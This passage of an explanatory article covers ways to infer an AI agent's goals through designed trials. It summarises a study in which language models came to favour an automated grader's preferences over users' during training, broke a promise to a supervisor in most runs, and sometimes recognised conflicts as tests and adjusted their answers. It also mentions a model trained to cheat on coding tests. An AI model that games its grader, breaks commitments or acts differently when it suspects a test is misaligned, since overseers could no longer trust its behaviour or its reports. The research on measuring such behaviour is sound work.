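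Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents. In one experiment, the agent moved through mazes with three goals of different value, and the algorithm could choose among 100 mazes. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 runs as observing the mazes in rotation did after 100. The full version caught up after about 60 runs, so the first phase seems to be longer than necessary in practice. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If the agent wanders at random in such a maze, that shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same to it.

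The advantage of choosing environments actively depends on how they differ. In a second experiment with randomly generated environments, active choice made no difference when the environments all revealed the same things about the reward. When some were similar and others very different, the reward learned from 100 actively chosen runs led to a worst-case loss of 0.13 or 0.14 in new environments, depending on the version. Rotating through the environments led to a loss of 0.20, and staying in one led to 0.24. All the simulated agents followed the logit formula exactly, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work on a language model.

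### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI have tried deliberate variation on language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that aims for a high score from its grader and one that aims to do what users or developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. A longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the details.

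Researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run that had no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented articles, memos and textbooks about the preferences of different parties. One set described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing lists in Python, and users who preferred explicit loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the same model on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy then wrote more comprehensions than the second, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

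The reversal matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented EU law. They repeated the test with two other features of coding style. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training. When the conflict was between two other parties, the models' behaviour changed much less over training.

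In another experiment, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. Some documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and others described the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
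|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. An operator with only that figure could not have known that different beliefs about grading would cut the rate to 9%. The two stages also differ so much that a trial on one version of a model may poorly predict how the next version will behave.

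Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and that training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please one particular party, and the method usually identified that party. However, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

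This is strong evidence that behaviour can depend on beliefs about grading that would not show up in ordinary logs. But it comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training also produces a new model, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly check whether the training had changed anything besides the intended beliefs.

### What a trial can miss

A trial can differ from deployment in ways that affect the agent. If the operator swaps the teams' speeds for only 2% of tickets, the queues hardly change, so the trial can't show how the agent would respond to the longer queues that a full swap might cause.

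The agent may also recognise the trial as a test. Højmark and colleagues include a transcript in which a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. In another transcript, GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between grader and users as a test and writes the code in the style that users prefer. They selected these transcripts by hand, so the examples do not show how often this happens. Partly because of this risk, they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. An operator can reduce the risk by running the trial on randomly chosen live tickets, but an unusual new rule might still look like a test.

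Some rule changes are too dangerous to try, such as letting an agent issue refunds without a limit. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) consider the same problem in medical decisions. They start from a logged episode and known transition probabilities, and bound what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a small example, the probability of one outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. Two additional assumptions about how outcomes are related across scenarios reduced this range to exactly 0.4. Without such assumptions, wide bounds at each step can quickly compound and make the forecast for the whole episode useless. Even narrow bounds describe only the results of actions, so the operator still has to predict which actions the agent would take.

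### Using bounds to choose a trial

A trial of one rule may also give no information about how the agent would respond to another, but the operator can often see this in advance by computing the bounds for each possible trial. A trial can reveal more about the reward when the remaining reward functions predict more widely differing results. The table below compares the options for the ticket agent, with $w$ between 0 and 1. The last column assumes that the true value of $w$ is ¼.

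| Trial | Possible fast share | Tickets needed to estimate $w$ to within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1 unit for the fast path | 50% | No number is enough |
| Halve the reward for using the fast path | 62% to 73% | About 1,800 |
| Swap the teams' speeds | 27% to 73% | About 100 |

The operator can also compare a trial's cost with how much it would reduce the largest possible loss from a decision. In the earlier staffing example, the best plan without a trial could lose up to $34,500. A trial swap on 100 tickets would estimate the fast share to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the true share is in that range, the largest possible loss falls to about $14,700, so the trial could be worth nearly $20,000.

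The penalty trial gives no information about $w$, so it is a good test of the behavioural model. A share between 50% and 73% could mean that the agent responds to hidden context, acts partly out of habit, or values a unit of penalty less than the operator assumed. A mixture of logit choices could explain a share above 73% only if the tickets or what the agent values had changed.
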